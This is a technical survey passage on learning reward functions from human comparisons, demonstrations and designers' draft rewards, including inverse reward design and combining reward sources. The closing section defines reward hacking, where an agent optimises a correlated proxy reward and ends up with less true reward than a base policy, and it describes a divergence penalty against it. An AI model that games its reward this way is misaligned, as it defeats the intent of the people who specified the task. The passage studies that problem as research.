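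Suppose each step has a reward of −0.1 and the goal has a reward of 5, so reaching the goal is worth 50 steps. If a question asks about reaching the goal in 60 steps, going is worse than not going by 1, and the person answers wrongly 27% of the time. If it asks about 90 steps, going is worse by 4, and the error rate is only 2%. The questions that would narrow the range most are therefore often the ones with the highest error rates.

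An algorithm infers the weights by multiplying the probabilities of all the answers, which gives the likelihood of the weights, and then multiplying this by the weights' prior probability. Suppose the goal is equally likely to be worth 45 or 75 steps, each step costs 0.1, and the person chooses the goal when asked a question that tests whether it is worth more than 60 steps. The probability of that answer is 18% if the goal is worth 45 steps and 82% if it is worth 75, so the posterior probability of 75 is 82%. Because no single answer rules out a value completely, a second answer could move this probability either way, raising it to 95% if the person chose the goal again or returning it to 50% if they didn't.

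As with demonstrations, the size of the weights reflects how consistent the person is. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, limit the length of the weight vector to 1 and look mainly at its direction.

### Choosing the next question

Random questions waste a person's time, because the answers to many of them are already predictable. Sadigh and colleagues choose the question that removes the most volume from the space of possible weights. In Bıyık and Sadigh's description of the method, the algorithm keeps a sample of weight vectors drawn from the posterior, 1,000 in their experiments. If the person gives an answer that had a probability of 20% under some weight vector, 80% of that vector counts as removed. For each question, the algorithm calculates the total that each possible answer would remove and takes the smallest total as the question's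 score. It then asks the question with the highest score.

Suppose that under 900 of the 1,000 vectors, the person will almost certainly choose A. That answer would remove only about 100 vectors, so the question scores 100. A question on which the vectors split evenly scores 500. Choosing one question at a time in this way is not always optimal. But Sadigh and colleagues proved that, leaving aside sampling errors, it removes at least 95% as much volume as the best possible strategy when it is allowed three times as many questions.

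The person has to wait while the algorithm finds each question, so Bıyık and Sadigh generate ten at once. The ten highest-scoring questions tend to be nearly identical, so the algorithm starts with a larger set, then repeatedly finds the two most similar questions and drops the less informative one until ten remain. The drawback is that the algorithm cannot use the answer to one question in a batch to choose the other nine.

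In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues discovered that volume removal also has a basic flaw. A question that offers the same trajectory twice gets the highest possible score. Every weight vector gives each answer a probability of 50%, so either answer removes half of every vector, 500 in total. But the relative probabilities of the vectors don't change, so the algorithm learns nothing. In practice, the search usually settles on other questions, but these can be almost as useless. For a robot whose speed could be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second, the method might ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1.

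Bıyık and colleagues choose questions by information gain instead:

information gain = uncertainty about the answer − the person's own average uncertainty

Both terms are in bits, where 1 bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For two identical trajectories, the gain is 1 − 1 = 0. For a question that splits the weight vectors evenly and that anyone could answer with confidence, it is 1 − 0 = 1. If 45 and 75 steps are equally likely, the gain from the question about 60 steps is only about 0.3 bits, because the person would often be unsure. Offering three goals for 180 extra steps tests the same exchange rate but triples the difference in reward, which raises the gain to about 0.9 bits. This assumes that people answer more consistently when the difference in reward is larger, as the Bradley–Terry model implies.

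In four tasks, including driving and reaching with a robot arm, simulated users gave an average of 2.8 to 3.5 wrong answers to questions chosen by information gain and 5.1 to 6.0 to questions chosen by volume removal. Adding an "About Equal" option reduced the errors further, to between 1.1 and 1.7 with information gain. In user studies with 15 people in simulated tasks and 12 with a real robot, each participant answered 15 questions from each method in random order. Participants found the information-gain questions easier and, in the two simulated tasks, preferred the behaviour produced by the weights inferred from those questions.

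The same calculation provides a stopping rule when questions have a downside, such as taking up the person's time. The algorithm stops when the best remaining question would provide too little information to justify asking it. *APReL* (2021), a software library for this kind of learning, includes both selection methods and several others. One of the others chooses questions that help find the best behaviour, even if some weights remain uncertain. This suits a designer who wants only a well-behaved agent, since many different weights can lead to the same policy.

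*Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) gets more information from each comparison by also asking people about the features behind their choice. In simulations, this method reached the true weights much faster than comparisons alone, especially when people were fully aware of what they wanted.

### Cutting planes and invented trajectories

Shi and Knox's framework leaves the designer with a short list of terms, and they find the weights of these terms without using probabilities. They assume every answer is correct and keep the region of weights that satisfies all the answers so far. The algorithm computes a central point of this region and chooses a question that divides the region through that point, so either answer removes a substantial part. One version uses the analytic centre, the point where the product of the distances to all the region's boundaries is largest. Another uses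 the volumetric centre, which takes more account of the region's volume and suits cases where it is important to ask few questions.

The number of questions grows in proportion to

n log(nR ÷ ε)

where n is the number of weights, R is the size of the starting region and ε is the tolerance. With four weights, a starting size of 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, the expression is about 24. Making the tolerance ten times smaller raises it to about 33. The actual number of questions is a constant multiple of this, and Shi and Knox don't give the constant. The useful part of the result is that each further decimal place costs about the same number of questions. A small volume is also no guarantee that every weight is accurate, because the region can be long and thin, with one ratio almost settled and another still wide open.

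A boundary through the centre requires a particular pair of trajectories, and the environment may not contain such a pair. Shi and Knox therefore invent the trajectories and describe them only by their features. For example, a passenger might choose between a 20-minute trip that costs $4 and a 27-minute trip that is free. The algorithm can round the numbers and scale up the difference between the options without changing the exchange rate it is testing. Sadigh and colleagues also generate their own questions, but their trajectories obey the dynamics of the simulated world, so the person can watch them. An invented outcome may be hard to imagine or physically impossible, and Shi and Knox suggest making the options more realistic for non-experts.

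They describe the resulting region as free of conflicts. This is true by construction, because each boundary passes through the interior of the region, so part of the region remains whichever answer the person gives. But it also means the algorithm can't detect a mistake. Suppose the goal is really worth 50 steps and the person answers the question that tests 60 incorrectly. The region is now 60 to 90. The next questions test 75, 67.5 and so on, and the person correctly gives up each time. The region shrinks towards 60 without producing a contradiction.

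The final error is 10 steps, which may be tolerable. A mistake on a question that tests a value far from the true one causes a larger error, although the Bradley–Terry model predicts that such mistakes are rarer. A long run of answers on the same side can signal a mistake, and the designer could then repeat an earlier question. A probabilistic method makes the correction more or less automatically, since each later answer shifts some probability back to values below 60. Shi and Knox assume consistent answers and report no experiments with people, so it is unclear how often such mistakes would matter. The method also requires a weighted sum, so it would not work for the Door-Key sketch, which has four separate ranges.

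### What people judge when they compare

All these methods assume that people choose the trajectory with the higher total reward. This is plausible for complete runs, but researchers often show short clips to save time, and a clip can look good or bad because of what will happen after it ends. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of two clips of a fast car. In one, the car is heading for a brick wall but has not yet hit it, and in the other, it avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first clip contains more reward, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

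Knox and colleagues call the sum of rewards within a clip its partial return. Their alternative is regret, which measures how far the decisions in the clip fall short of the best possible ones. When actions have predictable results,

regret = best return from the start − (reward in the clip + best return from the end)

Suppose every step has a reward of −1 and the agent starts five steps from the goal, so its best return is −5. In one clip, it takes two steps towards the goal and ends up three steps away. Its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. In another clip, it takes two steps away from the goal and ends up seven steps away. Its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so a model based on partial return predicts that people are equally likely to choose either. A model based on regret predicts that 98% will choose the clip in which the agent gets closer to the goal.

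The sub-task rewards we infer depend heavily on how we model people's preferences. Suppose a person prefers a clip in which the Door-Key agent unlocks the door to one in which it stands still. If people judge by partial return, unlocking must earn a reward of its own, so ?₂ is positive. If they judge by regret, we learn almost nothing about ?₂, because unlocking the door brings the agent closer to the goal and we would expect the same preference even if ?₂ were zero.

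In another example from Knox and colleagues, an agent can play safe for a reward of 0 or take a gamble with an equal chance of winning some amount and losing 10. Gambling is the best policy if a win is worth 11, and playing safe is best if it is worth 9. A person who always chooses the clip with the higher partial return ranks a win above playing safe and playing safe above a loss in both cases, so we can't tell from their answers whether a win is worth 11 or 9. A person who judges decisions would prefer even a losing gamble to playing safe when a win is worth 11, and playing safe to even a winning gamble when it is worth 9.

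Random errors would in theory help us infer the sizes of rewards under partial return, because people make fewer mistakes when the difference in reward is larger. But according to the Bradley–Terry model, a person comparing a win with playing safe would err about once in 60,000 answers if the reward for a win were 11 and once in 8,100 if it were 9. Telling these two rewards apart would take more questions than anyone is going to ask.

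Under partial return, comparisons between clips of equal length also can't determine a constant cost per step. Adding 2 to the reward of every step adds the same amount to both clips, so a cost of 1 per step and a bonus of 1 per step predict the same answers, although an agent trained with the bonus would learn never to reach the goal. The answers in the example of the goal and the step cost revealed the cost of a step because the runs had different lengths.

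Knox and colleagues proved that enough regret-based comparisons identify a reward function whose best policies are correct. They also collected comparisons from people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks, using a grid world in which a vehicle makes deliveries. Regret predicted people's answers better than partial return did, and the reward functions it produced led to policies closer to what people wanted.

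The regret model has drawbacks too. It assumes people can recognise good decisions, which is less likely if they don't know the task well. An algorithm that uses the model also has to compute the best possible return under every set of weights it considers.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people compare behaviours by the quality of the decisions but the algorithm assumes they are adding up rewards. The algorithm then learns how much worse each action is than the best one. In the five-step example, a step towards the goal gets 0 and a step away gets −2, although the true reward for each is −1. Potential-based shaping produces these same rewards when the potential of each state is its true value. They might train an agent well, but they don't give the true reward for a step, and they would be wrong on a map with the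 goal somewhere else.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to get people to answer in the way a preference model assumes, rather than changing the model to match people. To be able to check the results, they taught participants the true rewards of the delivery task. Showing people each clip's partial return or regret moved their answers closer to what that measure predicts, and so did training them to calculate it. Rewording the question helped in some cases.

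Of these, training and rewording are the practical options, because displaying the measures requires already knowing the reward function. Training people to use regret led to better reward functions. Training them to use partial return made their answers fit that model more closely, but the resulting reward functions were comparatively poor, as one would expect if partial return carries less information about the best policy. On a new task with different rewards, people trained to use partial return still used it, but those trained to use regret did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and learning a second task tired them out.

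A designer can avoid much of this difficulty by showing complete runs from the same starting point. Knox and colleagues point out that regret and partial return always give the same ranking if actions have predictable results and both runs continue until the task ends. Complete runs take longer to watch, but the extra time may be acceptable when there are only a few weights to infer.

### Comparisons from an automaton

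A designer who has written down the steps of a task as an automaton can generate comparisons without asking anyone. Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues (2025), in *RLAF*, score each trajectory by

score = a × (sub-tasks completed in order) − b × (distance to the next sub-task)

where a is much larger than b. With a = 10 and b = 1, an agent that has the key and is three squares from the door scores 7, and one that is a single square from the key scores −1. The algorithm uses the scores only to decide which trajectory is better, so their exact sizes don't matter.

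It then trains a reward function to give the better trajectory a return that is higher by at least a fixed margin. If the margin is 1 and the returns are 0.6 and 0.2, the gap is 0.4 and the loss is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Once the gap reaches 1, the loss is zero and the pair no longer affects training. In the static version, the compared trajectories come from a random policy, and the reward function stays fixed after it is trained. In the dynamic version, the algorithm alternates between training the agent and updating the reward function with comparisons of the agent's latest trajectories.

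Alinejad and colleagues tested both versions in four grid worlds, a hilly track and a simulated warehouse, and compared them with several methods that use fixed numbers, including a reward machine that gave 1 for each correct transition and −0.1 per step. In the hilly track and the warehouse, both versions earned more reward than any alternative for the same number of steps. In two of the grid worlds, the dynamic version did best after enough training, and in the other two the results were closer.

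The learned reward function had an advantage unrelated to the sizes of its numbers, because the scores included the distance to the next sub-task, while the reward machine gave no reward for getting closer. Each alternative also used only one set of values, so better values might have narrowed the gap. The comparisons contain no new evidence about what people want. They turn an ordering the designer has already stated into a reward function that an agent can learn from. This is closer to potential-based shaping than to asking a passenger about tolls.

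### Demonstrations, corrections and stops as comparisons

Other kinds of feedback also imply that one trajectory is better than another. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to combine four kinds of feedback in a single set of inequalities over the same weights.

| Feedback | Better trajectory | Worse trajectory |
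|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The one the person chooses | The other one |
| Demonstration | What the expert does | Any alternative from the same start |
| Correction | The corrected version | What the agent did |
| Emergency stop | Staying where the agent stopped | What the agent would have done next |

For example, suppose an agent is about to cross one lava square and then reach a goal with a reward of 1. If a person stops it, and steps carry no penalty, the penalty for lava must be greater than 1.

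Larian and colleagues measured how far each kind of feedback narrows down the weights in a small grid world. With only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed them down most, because each one shows that the expert's actions were at least as good as all the alternatives. With unlimited feedback, comparisons did, because they can rank any two trajectories. Demonstrations only rank the best behaviour above the rest, so they don't show which of two bad outcomes is worse.

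Comparisons are less useful when the questions are poorly chosen. In a grid world with lava, random comparisons led to worse policies than random emergency stops did. Few of the random pairs differed in how much lava the agent touched, whereas people stop an agent just before it enters the lava, where the penalty is largest.

The environment also limits what any of this feedback can reveal. If every toll road in a city saves exactly ten minutes for $4, people's choices show whether ten minutes are worth $4 to them, but not how much more they would pay. Larian and colleagues prove more generally that when an environment doesn't let the features vary independently, some wrong weights fit all possible feedback from it but fail elsewhere. Shi and Knox's invented trajectories avoid this problem because they don't have to come from any environment.

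Larian and colleagues' solution is an algorithm that picks a few environments and then the most informative feedback within them. In both of their test domains, the resulting weights led to almost perfect behaviour in environments the algorithm had not used. However, it is a teaching algorithm that starts with the true weights, and its simulated feedback contains no errors. The results therefore show how little feedback could be enough, but a designer who is still looking for the weights will probably need more.

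### The cost to the person

Comparing two behaviours takes little skill, but each answer provides little information. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues note in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* that the answer to a question with two options contains at most 1 bit. Door-Key has four unknown numbers once the goal reward is fixed at 1. Narrowing each to a hundredth of its original range takes at least 27 answers, even if every question halves the remaining possibilities and the person never errs. This is about as many as participants answered in the user studies. If the numbers only have to be on the right side of a threshold, far fewer answers are enough.

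Zhou and Li needed just one demonstration for Door-Key, but someone had to be able to complete the task. Comparing trajectories doesn't require that ability, although someone or something still has to produce them. An untrained agent rarely reaches the goal in Door-Key, so nearly all pairs of its runs would consist of two failures, and comparing them would reveal nothing about the goal reward. Bıyık and Sadigh also note that what people prefer tends to differ from what they demonstrate. A driver who habitually speeds may want a self-driving car to keep to the limit, and only a comparison would show this preference.

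Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, use demonstrations to form a rough prior over the weights, then refine it with comparisons. This avoids many early questions whose answers would be obvious from a single demonstration. The prior has to be weak enough for the comparisons to override it, or the weights will still reflect the driver's speeding.

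## Treating the designer's draft numbers as evidence

Even a designer who has no demonstrations or comparisons has usually written down some reward numbers and adjusted them until the agent behaved well. Those numbers are evidence of what the designer wants, but only in the situations the designer had in mind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that must reach a target quickly and avoid grass where possible. Its designer expects only dirt paths and lawns, so the reward function has no penalty for lava. A robot that simply maximises this function may drive straight through lava.

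Inverse reward design treats the designer's draft, the proxy reward, as evidence about the true reward. In a training environment without lava, a reward function with a huge lava penalty would have led to the same behaviour as the one the designer wrote, so the designer could have meant either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to how people understand language. Listeners usually take "Some of the apples are red" to imply that not all are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. Inverse reward design similarly takes into account what other reward functions the designer could have written and how each would have worked in the training environment.

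### A model of the designer

The method assumes that designers tend to write proxies that lead to good behaviour in training. If the true weights are w, the probability that the designer writes a particular proxy is proportional to

exp(β × (w₁φ̃₁ + … + wₙφ̃ₙ))

Here φ̃ᵢ is the average value of feature i when an agent follows the proxy in the training environment. The sum in the inner brackets is therefore the true return of the behaviour that the proxy produces. β describes how good the designer is at writing proxies. If β is 0, all proxies are equally likely, and if it is very large, the designer almost always writes one of the best.

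Bayes' rule turns this around to give the posterior for the true weights:

P(w | proxy) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × (w₁φ̃₁ + … + wₙφ̃ₙ)) ÷ Z(w)

P(w) is the prior, and Z(w), the normaliser, is the sum of the same exponential over every proxy the designer could have written.

Suppose the training map has two routes to the target, one across 4 squares of grass and the other along 8 squares of dirt. Each dirt square costs 1. A grass square costs either 1 or 4, and a lava square either costs 20 or earns 20, since a robot that has never seen lava can't tell whether it is dangerous or valuable. All four combinations are equally likely at first. The designer's draft sends the robot along the dirt. Suppose half of all possible drafts would have done the same, and the other half would have sent it across the grass. With β at 0.5, the formula gives

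| True cost of a grass square | Return of grass route | Return of dirt route | Chance that the draft leads to the dirt route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | −8 | 12% |
| 4 | −16 | −8 | 98% |

The probability that the penalty for grass is 4 rises from 50% to 0.98 ÷ (0.98 + 0.12) ≈ 89%. It would rise to only 63% if β were 0.1, and to 98% if β were 1.

The table is the same whether the reward for lava is −20 or +20, because neither route crosses lava. The two possibilities therefore keep their prior probabilities of 50% each. This holds for any lava weight in the draft, because the draft's numbers enter the formula only through the behaviour they produce. Even if the designer chose the lava weight carefully, the method ignores that.

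This also limits how well inverse reward design can fill the holes in a reward program. In Door-Key, an agent that has fully learned the task picks up the key once whether the draft reward for doing so is 0 or 0.5, so this behaviour can't be used to determine which number is right. That is reasonable if the 0.5 was only there to help the agent learn, but it means the method can't help choose numbers that speed up learning.

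### The cost of the normaliser

The dirt route has a return of −8 under either grass cost, so the exponential in the posterior is the same for both and only the normaliser, Z, provides evidence about grass. If we count one draft of each kind, Z is 0.154 when grass costs 1 and 0.019 when it costs 4. The draft therefore supports a cost of 4, which makes the dirt route the best one available. At a cost of 1, the designer would have passed over a better route.

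Computing Z exactly would require working out how an agent behaves under every possible proxy, and there are usually infinitely many. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. In one, they draw a limited number of proxies at random, plan the best behaviour for each, and add up only those terms. This worked better when they also included the behaviour that is best under the candidate weights w.

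The other approximation replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over trajectories:

Z(w) = (sum of exp(w₁φ₁(ξ) + … + wₙφₙ(ξ)) over all trajectories ξ)^β

The posterior is then the one that maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning would give for β demonstrations of the robot's behaviour under the draft. In effect, the algorithm computes that behaviour, treats it as if an expert had demonstrated it β times, and infers the weights. Greater confidence in the designer corresponds to more demonstrations. In the example, β = 0.5 corresponds to half a demonstration and gives an 88% probability that grass carries a penalty of 4, compared with 89% from the exact calculation.

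### Planning for the worst case

The robot must now choose a route using its probability distribution over weights. Maximising the expected reward is the same as planning with the average weights, which discards the uncertainty. The average of −20 and +20 is 0, so the robot would prefer a lava square to a dirt square.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of weight vectors from the posterior and look for the trajectory with the highest worst-case reward across the sample. If both lava values are in the sample, a lava square counts as −20 and the robot goes around it. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the general aim as choosing actions whose rewards vary little across the sampled weights.

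The algorithm can look for the worst vector once for the whole trajectory or separately at each step. Suppose the sample contains two vectors, and two terrains, lava and ice, are unfamiliar. One vector gives lava −20 and ice +20, and the other gives the reverse. A path that crosses one square of each totals 0 under both vectors, so it looks fairly safe, but taking the worst case at each step gives −40. In preliminary tests, the step-by-step version avoided trouble far more reliably. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is because it only needs each terrain to have a bad value somewhere in the sample, whereas the whole-trajectory version needs a single vector that is bad for all of them.

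Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. Suppose a robot has to choose between actions A and B, and the sample contains two weight vectors.

| | A, vector 1 | A, vector 2 | B, vector 1 | B, vector 2 | Better worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original features | 10 | 2 | 6 | 5 | B (5 against 2) |
| Features measured relative to A | 0 | 0 | −4 | 3 | A (0 against −4) |

Under each vector, the difference between A and B is the same in both rows. Only the zero point of the features has changed, yet the choice reverses. This shift would not change the choice of an ordinary agent that maximises expected reward.

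Assigning zero reward to the robot's starting state makes it tend to stay put when it is very uncertain. Another option assigns zero reward to the average feature values from training, so that an uncertain robot tries to reproduce what it would have encountered there. A third compares each trajectory with all the others available under the same weights. The training average worked best in the preliminary tests, probably because the test maps were similar to the training maps. A robot in a very different place might be unable to reproduce its training experience.

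Caution has a drawback whichever reference point the designer chooses. The robot would avoid the red squares just as carefully if they were treasure instead of lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would pass up a giant pot of gold, and they suggest using the posterior to decide what to ask the designer next.

### Lavaland

"Inverse Reward Design" tested the method in Lavaland, a grid world with dirt, grass, lava and target squares. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The paper measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava and compared it with that of a robot that maximised the proxy reward as written.

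In the two easier versions, the robot had features that directly indicated the terrain, and the researchers chose the proxy at random. One version had a separate lava feature that was never active in training. The other had two sensors, each with its own features for grass, dirt and target. Their readings always matched in training, so nobody could have known which sensor the designer meant to rely on. In the test, one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. With inverse reward design, the robot usually avoided the lava in both versions. In the second, it went to a target that both sensors recognised.

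In two harder versions, the robot had no terrain features, only 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a distribution that depended on the square's terrain. The proxy was meant to give 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one version, the researchers fitted a weighted sum of the 50 numbers to these values, using 1,000 examples of the three known terrains. Many weight vectors matched the known terrains, and some of them implied a penalty for lava, so the robot again avoided most of the lava even though no single feature stood for it.

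In the other version, a classifier labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, and the proxy reward depended on the label. All the methods did much worse in this version. The map had several lava squares, so the classifier was fairly likely to mistake at least one for the target, and the robot then had a strong reason to go to that square.

These results show that the posterior is uncertain in the right places, but the test favors a cautious robot, because the only unfamiliar terrain was harmful and avoiding it had no downside. In the version with a lava feature, a simple rule against entering unfamiliar squares would have worked too. Another weakness is that no person wrote any of the proxies. A reviewer of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked to see the method on a real-world problem with a reward obtained from a human.

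### A separate draft for each environment

People did write the rewards in a follow-up study. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, start from a common frustration in tuning weights, which is that a change that fixes the behaviour in one environment often breaks it in another. They let the designer write a different reward function for each environment and combine the drafts afterwards:

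P(w | all drafts) ∝ P(w) × P(draft 1 | w) × … × P(draft N | w)

Each factor is the designer model from inverse reward design, applied to one environment. In the example, the designer could write a second draft for a map where the robot can cross one lava square or go around it along 8 squares of dirt. If the robot goes around under this draft, it becomes practically certain that the penalty for lava is 20. The designer doesn't have to put the drafts on a common scale, because only the behaviour in each environment counts. For instance, the first draft might have a weight of −1 for dirt and the second −0.1.

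In the first study, 30 people recruited online used sliders to set reward weights for five small grid worlds, once with separate weights for each world and once with a single set for all five. In the second, 60 people set four weights for a simulated robot arm that had to keep suitable distances from a person's head and torso, a vase and a table. Ratner and colleagues showed participants the path the true weights would produce and asked them to reproduce it. Across the two studies, drafting weights separately took 51.4% less time on average than drafting a single set, and scored 84.6% higher for ease of use. In new environments, the weights obtained by combining the separate drafts lost 69.8% less of the achievable true reward than the single set did.

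Some of this advantage could have come from the inference rather than from dividing up the work. Ratner and colleagues therefore also treated the single set of weights as evidence, as they had the separate drafts. This improved the single set's results, but separate drafts were still better.

Three more experiments, each with 80 participants, tested when the advantage disappears. Separate drafts helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five terrains. With only two terrains per environment, the right trade-off was easy to find with either method, and with all five, each draft was as hard to write as a single reward function for all the environments. Separate drafts were clearly faster with five environments but not with three, seven or nine, although they remained better in quality and ease of use.

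Environments also differed in how many weight vectors produced the right path. When few did, people took longer to find one, but the vector they found was more informative and generalised better. A designer choosing environments for this method therefore has to balance the effort of finding weights against the information they provide.

Participants could see the correct path, so they never had to decide what they wanted. The studies show that separate drafts make it easier to turn a known behaviour into numbers. Designers who are still unsure what behaviour they want may gain less.

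### Questions about reward functions

A draft reward function that works well in training shows which behaviour is best there, but not how the designer would rank the other behaviours. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a program that buys plane tickets. Its user would pay $5 extra to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She starts with a weight of −1 per dollar and adds −5 per stop when the program picks the wrong flight. It then picks the right one, a non-stop flight for $7, so she makes no more changes. The available flights never revealed that a penalty for overnight travel was missing, and the program later buys a cheap overnight ticket.

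In their method, the user chooses from a small set of reward functions, even if none of them is good. In the example, both options give stops a weight of 0. One would lead to buying a $6 overnight ticket and the other to buying an $8 daytime ticket. The user prefers the second, so if the flights are otherwise alike, avoiding an overnight flight must be worth at least $2 to her. Asking which of four reward functions is best has only 4 possible answers, but asking about pairs can reveal which of the 24 possible rankings is hers.

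Small questions also make the normaliser easy to compute, because it has only one term for each option on offer. Mindermann and colleagues plan the behaviour for a pool of 100 reward functions in advance, so no planning is needed while the user answers. They choose each question by its information gain, as Bıyık and colleagues did for pairs of trajectories. In another kind of question, the algorithm fixes most of the weights and the user sets the remaining one or few, for example with a slider.

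The tests simulated flight shopping and a grid with hot and cold objects, both with 20 features. Among randomly chosen questions of different sizes, small ones led to better behaviour in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five answers. Choosing questions for their information gain improved the results further.

The method also partly answers the objection that inverse reward design relies on weighted sums. Weighted sums make the calculation convenient, but the designer model needs only the true return of each behaviour, which can be calculated for any reward function. In one experiment, the algorithm inferred the true reward well even though that reward included products of pairs of features and the questions concerned only weighted sums. When the researchers restricted it to weighted sums, it converged on a wrong answer with little uncertainty left, and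 behaviour in new environments was poor. A designer therefore can't treat a narrow posterior as evidence that the assumed structure is right.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a related failure. If the robot received terrain as red, green and blue colour values, probably no weighted sum of the three would match what the designer wants. Better questions about the weights would not solve this.

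The simulated users in these tests made errors exactly as the algorithm assumed, with the same value of β, but real users may not. The questions also can't reveal anything about a feature that never appears in the training environment.

### Finding environments where the draft fails

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) addresses this by choosing the environments. The designer writes a draft for a few of them, and the algorithm infers a posterior over the weights. It then searches a large collection for the environment in which a new draft would reduce uncertainty the most. The designer watches how the agent behaves there and revises the numbers, and the process repeats. In the lava example, a map on which the robot can cross lava would be a good choice, because the two possible lava weights lead to different routes.

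The experiments used a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane among other cars and traffic cones. The reward function had six terms, including speed, lane position and distance from other cars. With simulated designers, the method found good weights faster than showing them random environments or the most crowded ones. Environments that looked easy were sometimes the most useful. On a nearly empty road with two other cars, for example, the draft reward led to a crash.

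In a study with 14 robotics experts from their own institution, He and Dragan counted seven kinds of violation, such as collisions and leaving the road. After four rounds, the weights from their method led to the fewest violations in new environments. They considered using such violations to select environments, as companies commonly do, but argue that this would miss subtler failures. Several of the environments the experts rated as most revealing involved no violation, and in some the car narrowly avoided a collision.

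This partly removes the need for designers to know in advance which environments matter. Someone still has to supply the collection, and if none of its environments contain lava, the algorithm can't propose one that does. He and Dragan warn that a robot could still fail unexpectedly if the real world differs drastically from the collection. Designers who notice a missing feature can add it, and the algorithm then goes back over all the earlier drafts with the longer list of features.

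The search takes a lot of computation because, in each round, the algorithm has to plan the agent's behaviour for every sampled weight vector in every candidate environment. With 500 vectors and 100 environments, that is 50,000 planning problems. He and Dragan could solve them in large batches because their simulated car follows simple, differentiable equations. They consider it intractable to train a reinforcement learning agent for each problem, so the method does not yet suit tasks like Door-Key when the agent has to learn by trial and error.

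### Repeated mistakes and conflicting sources

Multiplying the probabilities of several drafts assumes that the designer's mistakes are independent. Suppose the designer wrongly believes that the robot's wheels damage grass, and so sends it along the dirt in five environments like the first one. Each draft raises the odds that the penalty for grass is 4 by a factor of about 8.2. After five drafts, the odds are about 38,000 to 1, although all five drafts result from the same error.

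Inverse reward design assumes that a designer's draft reward function usually works in training. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues name this assumption as a limitation and propose studying designers' systematic errors. Experts submitted many faulty reward functions in Booth et al.'s hunger task, which is grounds for concern because inverse reward design would take the behaviour those functions produce as evidence of what the designer wanted.

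The effect of a wrong model of the designer on the inferred reward depends on the kind of error. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that one can construct small errors in a model of human behaviour that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They also identify assumptions, which they consider reasonable, under which the reward error is at most proportional to the model error. Under those assumptions, better models of designers would be worth the effort even if they remained imperfect.

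A conflict between two sources can also be a sign of a wrong model. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, give the example of someone who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. Multiplying the probabilities from the two sources can give an absurd result in such cases. Suppose that, based on her words, the probability that she prefers toast is 99%, pasta 1% and cake one in a million, and that her behaviour gives the same figures with toast and cake swapped. With equal priors, the product for pasta is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, while toast and cake each get about 0.000001. After rescaling, pasta has a probability of 98%, although each source gave it only 1%.

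Their method mixes behaviours instead of multiplying probabilities. To draw one weight vector, the algorithm

1. picks a random share, say 30%;
2. simulates a set of trajectories, 30% from an agent that follows the first reward function and 70% from one that follows the second; and
3. runs inverse reinforcement learning on the whole set.

Repeating this gives a range of weight vectors between the two sources. Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove that following any of these vectors yields at least as much true reward as following the worse of the two original reward functions. If both sources lead to the same amount of some feature, such as soap used for washing up, every sampled vector does too.

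This agreement helps if at least one source is right about the overall behaviour, but both could be partly wrong. A second version of the method therefore also allows for every reward function that takes each weight from one source or the other. Suppose one source has weights of 3 for cake, 0 for toast and 1 for pasta, and the other has 0, 3 and 1. If each source is wrong about the food it weights most highly, the true weights could be 0, 0 and 1, which would mean the person wants pasta.

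The difference matters in a small cooking task from Krasheninnikov and colleagues. The agent can turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or toast, but can't reverse any of these steps, so it tries to keep options it may need later. With the first version, it makes dough, which is useful for both cake and toast, while with the second it leaves the flour alone in case the person wants pasta. A designer has to decide how wrong the sources could be, because this can't be determined from the data alone.

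Both versions have been tried only in this toy environment, where the reward is a weighted sum and the rules for what each action does are known. Each sampled weight vector requires its own run of inverse reinforcement learning, which would be very slow in a larger task.

### Protecting against every correlated reward

More recent work drops the model of the designer. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) assumes only that the proxy reward correlates with the true reward in the situations that an existing policy, called the base policy, encounters. In traffic control, for example, the average speed of the cars is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as people drive as they usually do. The correlation r can be high in those situations and break down in others. The paper defines reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and ending up with less true reward than the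 base policy.

Their remedy is to penalise the agent for spending its time differently from the base policy. The penalty depends on the chi-squared divergence, which adds up

(new share of time − old share of time)² ÷ old share of time

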